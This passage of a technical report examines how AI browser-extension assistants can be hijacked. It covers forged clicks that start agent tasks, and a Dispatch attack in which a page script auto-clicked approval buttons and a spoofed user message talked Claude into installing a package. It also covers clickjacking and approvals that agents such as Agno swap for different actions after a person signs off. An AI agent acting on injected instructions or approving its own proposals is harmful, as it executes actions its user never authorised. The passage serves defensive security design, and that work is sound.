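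This would be less convenient for the user. A button labelled "Summarise my inbox" would open an empty panel and leave the user to type the request. The vendor could let the page suggest draft text in the panel, but the user would then have to notice if a hostile script had written it. Anthropic's nine fixed tasks are a different compromise, but a script could still start them. A safer version would show the chosen task in the panel and wait for the user to start it there.

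Some risk remains in any version. A hostile script could open the panel at a confusing moment, or display a message on the page asking the user to paste in certain words. But the attacker would have to persuade the user, which is harder than sending a message to a program and more likely to be noticed.

For an assistant that people mainly use from its side panel, the fifth design is best because it protects against both attackers and needs no keys. Server signing makes more sense for a vendor that must start detailed tasks from its website. Even then, the extension should treat a signed request as a proposal and ask the user to approve it in the panel.

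### Whether listing extension IDs solves the problem

LayerX also recommends restricting `externally_connectable` to trusted extension IDs instead of origins. In this setting, the `matches` list controls which web pages can connect, using address patterns, and the `ids` list controls which other extensions can connect, using their identifiers. Google documents the defaults, which are easy to get wrong.

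| What the manifest contains | Web pages that can connect | Other extensions that can connect |
|---|---|---|
| No `externally_connectable` setting | None | All |
| `matches` only | Those listed | None |
| `ids` only | None | Those listed |
| Both lists | Those listed | Those listed |
| The setting with neither list | None | None |

Taken literally, LayerX's advice is to close the direct channel from web pages (the third row). This would have blocked the ClaudeBleed script, but it would also have disconnected Anthropic's own website.

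So the advice removes the channel on which good and bad scripts on claude.ai look alike, rather than helping the extension tell them apart. LayerX also recommends signing requests between page and extension, but this would leave no direct channel for the signatures to protect. It therefore makes sense to treat the two recommendations as alternatives.

A vendor that closes the channel could restore its website's buttons by relaying window messages through a content script, which the setting does not affect. But any script on the page could use the relay, so the original flaw would return. Developers of Firefox extensions already face this choice because, according to MDN's *externally_connectable*, Firefox does not support direct messages from web pages to extensions, while Chrome and Safari do.

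Deleting the setting is also a mistake, because a hostile extension can then directly call any of the assistant's remaining handlers for outside messages. An assistant that needs no outside callers should keep the setting and omit both lists. Chromium's source code includes a warning for this case that "nothing will be able to connect", which is the intent here. The developer should also delete the handler, so that a later change to the manifest does not expose it to outside callers.

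An `ids` list is useful if the vendor has a second extension that needs to talk to the assistant, but each listed extension becomes another possible confused deputy. If it accepts commands from web pages without proper checks, it will pass them on under a trusted ID.

### How a page can recognise the real extension

Messages from the extension to the page raise the same question of who sent them. If the page shows "Email sent" when the extension reports success, a hostile script might try to fake that report. It might also pose as the extension to collect the page's request.

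A web page addresses its message to an extension ID, and Chrome delivers it to the extension with that ID. Seetharam and colleagues explain that the ID comes from the publisher's public key, so another extension in the store cannot simply choose the same one. Google's guide notes that an extension can answer a page through this direct route but cannot start a conversation with it.

There is an exception for extensions that someone loads from a folder on the computer, as developers do when testing. The Chromium project says such an extension can take the ID of a legitimate one, and doesn't count this as a security bug. The attacker would need access to the computer or would have to persuade the user to load the extension by hand. Chrome checks the contents of any extension it treats as coming from the store.

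The reply becomes less reliable once it reaches the page. A script in the main world can replace the function the vendor's code uses to send messages and return a fake reply. Forging a reply is even easier with window messages, because any script in the page can post one in the expected format.

Each installation of the extension could create its own key pair for signing replies and register the public key with the vendor's server when the user signs in through the side panel. The private key would stay in the extension's own storage, which other extensions cannot read. A single key built into the extension would not work, because anyone could download the extension and extract it. Each signed reply would include the page's nonce and a digest of the original request, to show which request the extension was answering.

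The vendor's server could then check that the reply came from the registered installation. The page could run the same check, but a hostile script could change the checking code or alter what the page displays afterwards. The side panel is therefore the right place to tell the user whether the email went out.

Signatures also don't keep a reply secret. If the extension sends the page a summary of the user's inbox, every script on the page may be able to read it. A reply should contain only what the page needs, such as confirmation that the panel has opened.

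### What a valid signature leaves open about the person

In the server design, a valid signature proves that someone with the vendor's private key signed this request for this account and this loaded page. Together with the nonce and expiry, it shows that the request is recent and that the extension has not accepted it before. The signature does not identify the script that asked for it, because the server could tell only that the request came from a logged-in session.

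A signature also provides no evidence that a person was involved. Suppose the user logs in, leaves the vendor's page open and goes to lunch. While the user is away, a hostile extension's script asks the server to sign a request to email report.txt to an outsider. The server signs it, and the assistant's extension finds every field correct.

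## Proving that a person clicked, on a surface other scripts cannot reach

The extension needs evidence that someone pressed a particular button so that it can refuse a request that a script makes while the user is at lunch. This evidence of a human gesture differs from evidence of who sent a message, such as a signature. A click on "Allow" suggests that somebody was there and agreed, but doesn't identify who made the request. The assistant needs both kinds of evidence before it emails report.txt to boss@example.test.

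Browsers give developers two signals that a person has made a gesture, but software can produce both without a person. Where the button appears matters at least as much, because if an attacker can draw on that part of the screen, a user's real click may approve something they didn't intend.

### What the browser records about a click

When someone clicks a button, the browser creates an event, a small object describing the click, and passes it to any code that is waiting for clicks on that button. Scripts can create events too. The property `event.isTrusted` is true if the browser generated the event and false if a script did, and scripts cannot change its value.

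The name promises more than the flag delivers, because several kinds of software can get the browser to generate a click.

| What caused the click | `isTrusted` | Did a person choose to click? |
|---|---|---|
| A mouse, touchscreen or keyboard | True | Yes |
| A screen reader or voice-control program | Normally true | Yes, through the program |
| A script in the page, or a content script | False | No |
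| A tool using the browser's debugging interface | True | No |
| A desktop program that simulates a mouse | True | No |

Someone who cannot use a mouse may tell a voice-control program to press "Allow". The program passes the command through the operating system's accessibility functions, and the browser generates the click. The user has consented, but could not do so this way if a developer found a way to refuse every click made by software. However, a hostile desktop program can call the same functions, and the extension cannot reliably distinguish the two cases from the click event.

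The debugging interface lets developers test websites with simulated clicks and typing. An extension can use it if it has the "debugger" permission. Claude's extension does, so Claude's clicks on a web page can carry the same flag as the user's. If the approval button were on that page, the flag would not stop a misled assistant from approving its own proposal. A hostile extension with the permission could also click the button, although Chrome shows a notice while an extension is debugging.

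User activation is the browser's record that someone has recently interacted with a page. A page gains it when the user clicks, taps or presses almost any key, and one form of it expires after a few seconds. Browsers use it to decide, for example, whether a page may open a pop-up window. It is weaker evidence than a trusted click because it isn't tied to any button. If the user types a message on claude.ai, any script on that page can use the resulting activation for the next few seconds.

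An extension should also read the flag directly from the event, in its own content script or page. It should not rely on a message from the website reporting a trusted click, because any script on the website can send that message.

### A task that a forged click could start

In May, Manifold Security reported that a forged click could start any of the nine fixed tasks that Anthropic still allowed web pages to request after ClaudeBleed. A content script on claude.ai waited for a click on a specific button, read a task name from it, and had the extension open the side panel with that task loaded. According to The Hacker News, the content script never checked `isTrusted`. Another extension with access to claude.ai could therefore add the button and forge the click.

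Some of the nine tasks do more than read. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* (2026) describes one in which Claude finds promotional emails in the user's Gmail inbox and clicks their unsubscribe links. The trade site IT-Branschen lists creating meetings in Google Calendar and updating sales leads in Salesforce. Other tasks use the food-delivery service DoorDash and the property site Zillow.

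In the default mode at the time, "Ask before acting", the forged click loaded the Gmail task into the side panel but did not approve its actions. Claude then showed an approval box and could not read any mail until the user clicked it. If the user had switched to "Act without asking", the same task ran with no prompt.

Manifold scored the flaw separately for each mode under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. It gave 7.7 ("High") for the default mode and 9.6 ("Critical") for "Act without asking". Both modes lack the same check, so the difference reflects how much protection Manifold thought the approval box gave. Manifold was rating a flaw it had found itself, and 7.7 seems severe for an attack that still needs the user's agreement. But the user would be looking at a task that Anthropic had written, in Anthropic's own panel, with nothing to show that a stranger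 had started it.

Manifold proposed one extra line of code to reject clicks made by scripts. Anthropic should add it, but a script that controls the page could still disguise the button so that the user clicks it while trying to do something else. The browser would correctly mark that click as trusted. Having the user start the task in the panel instead would guard against both kinds of click.

### A permission mode set by a web address

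Manifold also found that the extension's side panel, a web page with its own URL, started with all permission checks switched off if the URL contained a certain setting. A red banner warned that Claude could take most actions online, but The Hacker News notes that it appeared only once the privileged session was already running.

Nobody could exploit this from outside at the time, because only the extension could build such a URL. TechRadar reports that only Anthropic's scheduled-tasks feature was meant to build one, but that the panel applied the setting no matter who had built the URL.

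Manifold reported both problems on 21 May 2026, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day. Anthropic closed the forged-click report as already covered by ClaudeBleed and classed the URL report as informative, arguing that the extension sets this option only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended.

Anthropic's description of the URL problem was accurate, since Manifold had no way to reach it from outside. But the defence then works only if no other part of the extension ever passes on an outsider's URL. A few weeks earlier, LayerX had shown that a hostile extension could open a separate side-panel session that behaved much like the unattended mode. Manifold proposed that the panel ignore the URL and always start by asking the user. Scheduled tasks could still run if the service worker kept its own record of the tasks the user had authorised and checked that record before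 each run.

### The state of the fix

The code behind both problems was unchanged in version 1.0.80, eight releases after the one Manifold first examined. The Hacker News found no patch as of 14 July, no security advisory from Anthropic, and no entry for either flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

Neither Anthropic nor Manifold appears to have announced a fix since then. Anthropic's *Release notes* list none up to early November, but they also omit the extension's general release in August, so the lack of an entry is weak evidence that the flaws remain. A later version may have fixed them without an announcement.

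Users are now less likely to see an approval box, because automatic approval is the default. @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供* (2026) reports that a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match.

If the forged click still works, this comparison may not catch it, because the text of the fixed task would take the place of the user's request, and reading Gmail would match a task about reading Gmail. Nobody seems to have published a test of this case.

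Anthropic tested the classifier against prompt injection, together with another safeguard that scans web content for hidden instructions. It ran 129 scenarios ten times each. According to @IT, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Those attacks hid instructions in material that Claude read while working. A forged click delivers an instruction as the task itself, so these results do not apply to it.

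### Dispatch: approval buttons on a page the attacker controls

In the Manifold case, the attacker could start a task but not click the approval box in the side panel. Anthropic's Dispatch feature put the approval buttons on a web page, where a hostile extension could click them.

Anthropic launched Dispatch in March 2026. The user sends a task from a phone, and Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, carries it out on the user's computer with the files and programs there. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* warned that a manipulated instruction could lead to actions that are difficult or impossible to undo. When a task needs permission, for example to run a command, Dispatch forwards the request to the user. Anthropic says Dispatch refuses the request if nobody answers within ten minutes.

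Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, found that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai. An extension that could run a script on claude.ai could therefore send instructions to the desktop assistant as if it were the user. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) adds that the website showed no link to Dispatch.

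In the test, the script sent four prompts asking Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, until a follow-up message in the user's voice offered reassurance. The approval prompts appeared on the web page, where the script checked for "Allow" buttons every second and clicked any it found. Claude installed the package, which opened Calculator to prove that the researchers' code had run. The extension stayed within its browser permissions, but the command ran on the desktop with Claude's much wider access.

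The ten-minute limit did not help because it covers only prompts that nobody answers. Checking `isTrusted` on the page would have stopped this script but not the attack in general, because a hostile script on the page can interfere with the check. Weizman also found that a logged-in session could reach the API behind the page, so a script might be able to send an approval without a click. Claude Desktop needs evidence that does not pass through the web page, such as a click in its own window or an approval on a second device.

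#### What Forever Security showed and what it only described

Forever Security ran its test with the browser and Claude Desktop on one computer. Weizman argues that the extension could also reach a different computer signed in to the same Claude account. If someone used a personal account both at home and on a work laptop, a hostile extension at home could run code on the laptop. This follows from how Dispatch connects devices, and the researchers say they have seen personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch switched on at their customers' workplaces. They did not demonstrate the attack between two computers, and they report no real attacks, either on one computer or between two.

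Weizman also says that extensions can carry out the same attack through two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions. He tests neither in the disclosure but promises a later article about them. The claim is plausible because both features let a website direct an assistant on the user's computer, but an attack would also depend on where each feature asks for approval.

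Since June, according to Anthropic, administrators of Team and Enterprise plans have been able to require members to verify a device before using it to control Claude Code remotely. This should make it harder to attack a work computer from an unverified home computer, but it probably does little against a hostile extension in the browser of a verified device.

#### Where Dispatch stands now

Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted the report as valid five days later, but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. In October, Anthropic told the researchers it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month.

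It missed that target. *Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch, son agent piloté depuis le smartphone* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Anthropic emailed users on 30 November to say it would shut Dispatch down in stages from 7 December. *Anthropic dice addio a Dispatch* (TuttoTech, 2026) adds that the date varies by account and that each user gets a notice in Claude seven days beforehand. Dispatch is closed to new users, but existing users can keep using it until their shutdown date.

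At the start of December, the flaw probably still affected people who had Dispatch switched on, because Weizman wrote in November that attackers could exploit it until the feature was gone, and no fix has been reported. Projects, the replacement Anthropic suggests for individual subscribers, can also carry out tasks on the user's computer. Its safety will depend partly on where its approval buttons appear.

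### Clickjacking

An attacker who cannot forge a click may still be able to trick the user into clicking the wrong thing, which is called clickjacking. In the classic version, the attacker's page loads a real website in an invisible frame on top of its own content. The user thinks they are pressing "Play", but the click lands on a "Confirm" button in the hidden frame. Because a person did click, checking `isTrusted` or user activation does not detect the attack.

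Web developers have several standard defences:

- The website tells the browser which other sites may display it in a frame. The modern way is the `frame-ancestors` rule in its Content Security Policy, and the older way is a header called `X-Frame-Options`.
- The website marks its session cookie `SameSite`, so that the browser generally leaves the cookie out when another site loads the page in a frame. The hidden page is then logged out, and its buttons do little harm.
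- The button ignores clicks for a short time after it appears. This helps when an attacker makes a prompt pop up just as the user is about to click in the same place.
- The page asks the browser whether other content is covering the button. Chrome supports such a check, but not every browser does.

The short delay matters even on a site that cannot be loaded in a frame. An attacker can place an ordinary window over the real page and ask the user to double-click. The window closes at the first click, and the second click lands on the button underneath.

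Websites cannot normally load an extension's pages in a frame, but the extension's developer can allow this by listing a page under `web_accessible_resources` in the manifest. An approval page should never be on that list, because a website could then hide the approval button under something harmless.

The rules about frames block attacks from other websites, but not from a script already on the same page as the button. That script can make the button transparent, move it under the pointer or change the text around it. Both an injected script and a hostile extension can do this, so an approval button inside a web page remains exposed even if the developer has followed all the usual advice.

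### Which attackers can reach which surface

A trusted surface is a place on the screen where a given attacker can neither draw nor click. No surface is trusted against every attacker. The table covers four places where an assistant could ask for approval.

| Where the prompt appears | Script injected into a trusted site | Hostile extension | Misled assistant | Code with the user's privileges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
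| Dialog inside the web page | Can alter it and get it clicked | Can alter it and get it clicked | Can click it | Can draw on it and click it |
| The extension's side panel | Can do neither | Can do neither | Can click it only if its tools reach beyond web pages | Can draw on it and click it |
| Permission dialog drawn by the browser | Can do neither | Can do neither | Can click it only if its tools reach beyond web pages | Can draw on it and click it |
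| Operating-system prompt | Can do neither | Can do neither | Can click an ordinary one if it controls the desktop | Can usually draw on and click an ordinary one, but not a protected one |

Developers like putting the approval dialog inside the web page because the prompt appears next to the thing it concerns. A content script can hide parts of its dialog from ordinary page scripts and can check `isTrusted` where the page cannot interfere. This stops simple forged clicks, but a script can still cover or disguise the dialog, and the assistant can click it with the same tools it uses on the rest of the page.

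Chrome does not let a website or another extension run scripts in an extension's side panel, and the "debugger" permission does not normally give one extension access to another's pages. An assistant misled by a prompt injection is harder to keep out. It cannot reach the panel if its tools work only in ordinary tabs, but some assistants can operate the whole desktop. Anthropic calls this kind of access computer use and says that Claude "clicks, types, and navigates your screen directly". The developer must then block the assistant from the approval prompt in ordinary program code, because a prompt injection could override an instruction to the model not to click "Allow".

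**Browser dialog.** Chrome draws its own permission dialogs, such as the one for camera access, and writes their text, so an assistant cannot use one to show the recipient and attachment of an email. JavaScript's `confirm` function lets a developer choose the message, but any page script can open a similar dialog, and a tool with debugging access to the tab can accept the dialog automatically. Browser dialogs suit broad decisions, such as whether an extension may work on a site at all.

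**Operating-system prompt.** An extension needs a companion desktop program to show an operating-system prompt. Web pages and other extensions cannot reach an ordinary dialog window from that program, but other programs running as the same user can usually click it. Windows can show administrator prompts on a separate protected screen that those programs cannot draw on or click. However, such a prompt names the program requesting administrator rights rather than the action, so it is no better than a browser dialog for approving one email. Code with the user's privileges could also avoid the prompt by tampering with the assistant.

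For an assistant that runs as an extension, the side panel is the best of the four surfaces for everyday approvals. It keeps out both web-page attackers, and the developer controls what it displays. The 2026 disclosures support this choice. Page scripts could not click the side-panel prompts in either the ClaudeBleed or the Manifold case, but they could click the Dispatch buttons on claude.ai. This is an uncontrolled comparison of a few flaws in one company's products, but it is consistent with how Chrome separates extensions from pages.

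A developer still has to build the panel carefully. For the email to boss@example.test, the approval could work as follows:

1. The service worker stores the proposed email and chooses the permission mode from its own settings. It takes neither from the panel's URL.
2. The panel shows the email with "Allow" and "Deny" buttons. "Allow" is not preselected, so a stray press of the Enter key cannot approve anything.
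3. The panel ignores clicks on "Allow" for about half a second after the prompt appears, and again if anything in it changes.
4. When the user clicks, the panel checks that `isTrusted` is true and sends the answer to the service worker.
5. The service worker checks the sender's address. Chrome reports the extension's own address for a message from the panel and the website's address for a message from a content script, so the worker can refuse any approval that comes from a web page.

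An attacker can still draw a convincing copy of the panel inside a web page, or show a message telling the user to press "Allow" in the real one. Clicking the copy does no harm by itself, because the service worker does not accept answers from web pages. The message is more dangerous because the user then clicks in the real panel, and the service worker accepts that answer. The user's remaining protection is to read the prompt, so it must describe the email accurately.

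## Tying an approval to one exact action

Action binding means that an approval permits only the exact action the user saw and approved. Without it, an extension could send a different email from the one the user saw, even if the prompt was accurate and the click was genuine. Between the click and the sending, the assistant may repeat its call with a different recipient, another program may alter the stored request, or the extension's own code may fill in a missing value.

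### What an approval can cover

A developer can make the same "Allow" button grant very different amounts of authority. The table shows what the assistant could do after a user clicks "Allow" on a request to email report.txt to boss@example.test.

| What the software records as approved | What the assistant may then do |
|---|---|
| The session | Anything it proposes until the session ends, including deleting the mailbox |
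| The tool | Send any email to anyone |
| The arguments | Send this text and this file to this address from this account |
| The effect | Whatever puts report.txt in the boss's mailbox and nobody else's |

Approving a session or a tool creates a standing grant. This can be sensible, because someone who asks the assistant to sort 200 emails may not want 200 prompts. But it is a flaw if the prompt shows one email and the software records only that the user approved the session.

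Action binding means recording the tool, the target and the arguments. Recording the effect would protect the user better, but the extension cannot detect most of an email's effects. For example, it can record which addresses it gives to the mail service, but not whether boss@example.test forwards mail to a colleague.

### The precedent in European payment rules

Banks faced this problem before AI assistants did. A one-time code from a banking app shows that somebody has the customer's phone. If the code isn't tied to a specific payment, a fraudster who gets the code can use it to approve a different payment.

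The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses this with a requirement called dynamic linking. It covers remote electronic payments for which the payment provider must check at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. For these payments:

- The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
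- The provider must accept the code only for that original amount and payee.
- Any change to either one must invalidate the code.

The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering. The rules do not require a particular technology. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), a provider may base its codes on one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic methods.

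The regulation also allows something like standing grants. A payer can create a list of trusted payees, or a series of payments with the same amount and payee. The provider must authenticate the payer fully when the payer sets up the list or series, but may skip this for later payments under it. An assistant could copy this with a grant for emails to boss@example.test, which is much narrower than a grant for everything on the webmail site.

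For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the named payees. As worded, the rule does not require the code to be linked to each payee's amount. Swapping two people's wages in a payroll batch would change neither the total nor the payees. Binding therefore protects only the details the developer or regulator chooses to include.

Payments are simpler than most actions an assistant takes, because most of what can go wrong involves the amount or the payee. An email can do harm through its text, its attachment or a hidden copy to a third person, so the approval has to cover all three.

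### Writing the email down in one form

The extension needs a fixed way to describe an email before it can check whether two emails are the same. It starts with a closed argument schema, a complete list of the arguments a tool accepts and the type of each. For the running example, the schema could be:

```
account:      one mail service address
to:           list of email addresses, at least one
cc:           list of email addresses, may be empty
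bcc:          list of email addresses, may be empty
subject:      text
body:         text
attachments:  list of files, each with its name and a digest of its contents
```

The extension rejects any call that contains an argument not listed in its schema. Otherwise an assistant could add an argument that the approval code ignores but the mail service acts on, such as a second field for blind copies. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) use closed schemas of this kind in the approval system they built for their experiments in *Approve What, Exactly?*. Their system also allows at most one amount in a payment and never adds amounts up, so an attacker cannot hide a payment of 10,000 by adding a second amount of minus 10,000.

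The schema includes a digest of the attachment's contents because, if the approval covered only the name report.txt, another program could change the file's contents before the extension sent it.

The next step is to put the action into a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it down. Assistants usually express tool calls in JSON, a text format for structured data, and the same data can be written in many ways. Changing the order of the recipient and subject fields, or adding extra spaces, would change the digest even though the meaning stays the same.

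The RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* defines one way to remove such differences. It sorts the properties in a fixed order, writes numbers and text according to strict rules, and accepts only a restricted kind of JSON. The restriction rules out repeating a property name, which matters because two programs may disagree about which of two "to" fields counts. In this scheme, the email to the boss looks like this, with *f* standing for the digest of the file and line breaks added for reading:

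```
{"account":"https://mail.example.test",
 "attachments":[{"digest":f,"name":"report.txt"}],
 "bcc":[],
 "body":"The report is attached.",
 "cc":[],
 "subject":"Weekly report",
 "to":["boss@example.test"],
 "tool":"send_email"}
```

JCS is a published specification but not an Internet standard, and it standardizes only the format. Two spellings of the same address, or the same recipients in a different order, still produce different output, so the developer has to resolve these differences first. Kodathala and colleagues convert email addresses to lower case, replace relative file paths with full ones, and store a shell command as a list of separate arguments.

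*Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents execute, sets the more ambitious goal that actions with the same meaning should always have the same canonical form. A developer does not need to achieve this fully. If two equivalent emails get different canonical forms, the user sees an unnecessary prompt. The more serious error is giving two different emails the same form, because the user's approval then covers an email they never saw. The canonical form should therefore keep any difference that might matter.

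Small deviations from the scheme can also cause compatibility faults. Microsoft's approval software, for example, writes decimal numbers in the style of the programming language Python. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would produce a different digest in a checker written in another language. The checker would then refuse a valid approval, but it would not accept a false one.

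### Adding a recipient changes the digest

Let *A* be the email that the user approved, *C*(*A*) its canonical form and *H* a secure hash function. The digest of the approved action is

*d*<sub>A</sub> = *H*(*C*(*A*)).

Now suppose a misled assistant adds collector@example.test as a hidden recipient, producing a new email, *B*. Its canonical form contains `"bcc":["collector@example.test"]` where the original contained an empty list, so its digest, *d*<sub>B</sub> = *H*(*C*(*B*)), differs from *d*<sub>A</sub>.

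A digest protects only the fields it is computed from. The IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal for records of agent decisions, computes an action digest from the agent, the type of action, the required permissions and the time. It omits the action's arguments, so emails to two different people at the same recorded time would have the same digest. The draft uses the digest to match records from different control systems, but a developer who reused it to bind approvals would not be tying them to a particular recipient.

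### The approval record and the final comparison

When the user clicks "Allow", the service worker saves an approval record. Kumar (2026), in *Loopjacking*, lists the fields such a record needs, and for the email they could look like this:

```
action:       d_A, with the full canonical form
requested by: the assistant, in side-panel session s
approved by:  user-4821
decided:      the time of the click
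expires:      two minutes after the click
nonce:        a fresh random value
status:       unused
```

The prompt should show the user the same data that the digest covers. If the extension writes the prompt from a shortened description and computes the digest from something else, the digest ties the approval to an email that the user never saw.

Just before sending, the service worker makes its final check:

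1. It assembles the email completely, including any default values, and reads the attachment into memory.
2. It converts the result to canonical form and computes the digest.
3. It finds the approval record and checks the user, session, expiry time and status.
4. It compares the new digest with *d*<sub>A</sub>. If they differ, it refuses the email or shows a new prompt.
5. It sends exactly the data it has just checked, without reading the file or asking the assistant again.

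Kumar stresses that the comparison has to come after every step in which an attacker could influence the action. If the extension checked the email first and then inserted a signature or resolved a contact's name, those changes would not be checked.

A simpler option is to send the stored email and ignore any new arguments from the assistant. Kodathala and colleagues do this in their system, which refuses the request if the assistant submits arguments that no longer match. An extension whose service worker stores the complete email may not need a digest, since it can compare the fields directly. Digests are more useful when the approval passes between programs, for example when a phone signs it and a server verifies it.

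The check belongs in the code that performs the action, because every route to the action passes through that code. TYPO3's *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding* (2026), a design record for an AI extension to the website software, describes a digest check that developers put in the code behind one approval screen. A second screen could approve the same kind of action but supplied no digest.

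This method works best if the extension sends the email through the mail service's programming interface. If the assistant instead clicks "Send" on the webmail page, the extension can read the recipient and text just before the click, but the page's code controls what is sent and could change them afterward. For sensitive actions, developers should use a programming interface where one exists.

### Released products that lost the link

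Kumar tested whether agent products keep an approval attached to the action the approver saw. He coined the term loopjacking for cases where a person approves one action and the product uses the approval for another. This can happen when the product shows an incomplete description, or when someone changes the pending action after the approval.

Agno AgentOS, a system for running AI agents on a server, had the second problem. In the test, a user without the right to approve payments requested a transfer of 20 units to an approved vendor, and an administrator approved it. The user then continued the task with a transfer of 2,000 units to another account, and AgentOS carried it out. AgentOS had checked that no approval was outstanding and that the call had the original identifier, but it did not compare the new arguments with the approved ones.

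The transfers were mock entries in a log. The substitution worked in all five attempts on each of seven releases, the last of which was 3.0.9. When the user tried the large transfer without an approval, AgentOS refused, so the administrator's approval provided the missing authority.

LangGraph Agent Server, another system for running agents, allowed the same substitution in 12 tested versions, but only when the permission policy let someone who could not approve an action edit it while it was waiting for approval. Removing that editing right stopped the attack. Kumar regards this restriction as a useful addition to binding but not a replacement, because legitimate updates and retries can also change a pending action.

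Version 2026.2.23 of the AI assistant OpenClaw showed the approver only part of a command and then ran all of it. The next version checked the complete command and rejected the mismatch.

Kumar also tested OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. It can save a task while waiting for approval and resume it later. He changed the arguments in the saved task but kept the call's identifier. The toolkit detected the change in all three attempts on each of two versions and ran nothing. Pausing and resuming a task is therefore safe if the software keeps the approved arguments and compares them with the ones it is about to use.

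Kumar chose these products to illustrate different mechanisms, so his results don't show how common the flaw is. He also worked alone, but Kodathala and colleagues later reproduced the Agno result and found that it still held in version 3.1.3, the newest they tested.

### "Approve What, Exactly?"

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published the broadest test of approval binding so far. They ran twelve attacks against existing approval designs, audited ten agent runtimes (the software that runs an agent and its tools), and compared nine ways of asking for approval in a system they built.

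The comparison used 27,108 scripted trials in which a fully compromised agent tried to cause harm while working on a harmless task. The researchers also replayed 609 combinations of user tasks and injected instructions from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. They judged success by what reached a mock email, file or payment service, not by what the agent reported.

No people took part. The researchers instead wrote programs that stood in for the approver:

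- One compared everything on the prompt with what the task required, which no person would do so reliably.
- One read only prominent details and missed each kind of difference at an assumed rate. It overlooked a changed name in front of the @ sign 20 per cent of the time, and a clearly different host 5 per cent of the time.
- One approved without reading 30 per cent of the time.
- One became more likely to approve as the number of prompts grew.
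- One believed the agent's own description whenever the prompt included it.

In a separate experiment, 15 language models acted as approvers. These simulations are very relevant to whether approvers notice a suspicious prompt, but much less relevant to whether software can swap an action after approval, because the approver has already decided by then.

#### Substitution after approval

In one of the nine methods, the user approved a session with a passkey, a signing key held on their phone, but the approval did not specify the action. Attackers who changed the action's arguments after the approval succeeded every time. They also succeeded every time against a one-time code, because the code contained no information about the action. They never succeeded when the system bound the approval to the arguments.

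The results were the same for a file swap, in which the agent got approval for a path and then made it point to a different file. They were similar for replaying a used approval.

The researchers also tested standing grants. A user approved a status email and allowed "similar" ones, and the agent then tried to email a new recipient. The attempt always succeeded under the unbound session approval but never in the researchers' full system, which lets a grant vary only capped amounts and free text of limited length, not recipients, accounts, file paths or web addresses. The other bound methods had no grants, so the new email produced an ordinary prompt. The simulated approver who read only prominent details missed the changed recipient 20 per cent of the time.

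The researchers say they expected the substitution result, because a changed action cannot run if the software refuses every action whose digest doesn't match. The trials mainly show that their program enforces this rule correctly and that the unbound methods offer no accidental protection. The researchers designed both the attacks and the defence, and each attack scenario used a single scripted technique. An attacker who adapted to the defence might therefore find an attack they did not test.

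#### What agent runtimes do by default

For the audit, the researchers wrote a test for each runtime and used a simple stand-in for the language model. A runtime failed if someone using its documented way to resume a task could change what ran after the approval. To pass, it also had to resist someone who could alter the stored task. The audit produced eight results because some runtimes had two approval methods and others had none that the researchers could test for binding.

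| Runtime and approval method | Result | What decides which arguments run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Binds | The approved arguments; a resumed task with different ones stops |
| AutoGen, approval for running code | Binds | The exact code that the approver saw |
| MCP Python SDK | Binds | Arguments that stay on the server |
| Google ADK | Partly | The original call, unless someone can write to the session store |
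| LangGraph | Fails | Whatever the saved task contains when it resumes |
| Agno | Fails | Whatever the saved task contains when it resumes |
| Pydantic AI | Fails | A message history supplied by the caller |
| CrewAI, check before a tool call | Fails, low severity | Arguments that later code can change after the check |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its approval form displays whatever text the server supplies. The MCP Python SDK passes because others cannot reach the arguments, but Kodathala and colleagues note elsewhere that the user's answer to the form is not tied to any particular action.

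These results describe default behaviour. A developer who builds on LangGraph or Agno could store the approved arguments and check that they still match before execution. The audit did not cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, and none of the eight results concerns a browser extension. Still, the audit shows that developers can't assume a runtime's built-in approval step ties an approval to one exact action.

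#### Google's payment protocol and Microsoft's toolkit

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) was one of two existing designs that did well in the tests. It lets a user sign a mandate, a statement of what an agent may buy. AP2 rejected payments with cancelling amounts, payments to a disguised recipient, and attempts to use a mandate for another payee or currency. It stores the amount as a single whole number and identifies a merchant by an ID instead of a display name. The test for substitution after approval did not apply to AP2.

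An AP2 mandate can set a total budget, but the protocol's code enforces it only if the developer using it records earlier payments and adds them up. Otherwise, two payments that are each below the limit can both go through even if together they exceed it. AP2's sample approval screen also had display flaws, which did not affect the signed data.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit enforces rules on agents while they run and records what they do, as Siddique (2026) explains on Microsoft's developer blog. Its approval design computes a digest of the whole action and checks it again at execution. When Kodathala and colleagues changed an action after approval, the toolkit refused it because the digests did not match. Adding a recipient in an unexpected field also changed the digest. The design does not accept a language model's opinion in place of a required human approval. Kodathala and colleagues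 called it the strongest of other people's designs that they had tested.

AP2 and Microsoft's toolkit already provide action binding. Neither is a browser extension, but the service worker in the running example could make the same comparison.

### A seven-field token for Claude Code

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) examines how approvals work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Wang gave Claude Code harmless tasks in specially prepared environments and counted how often it did something beyond what the user had approved. Unlike in the other studies, nobody attacked the assistant. The paper is a working draft from September 2026 and covers only one version of Claude Code with one model.

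Wang then built a token that ties an approval to seven fields:
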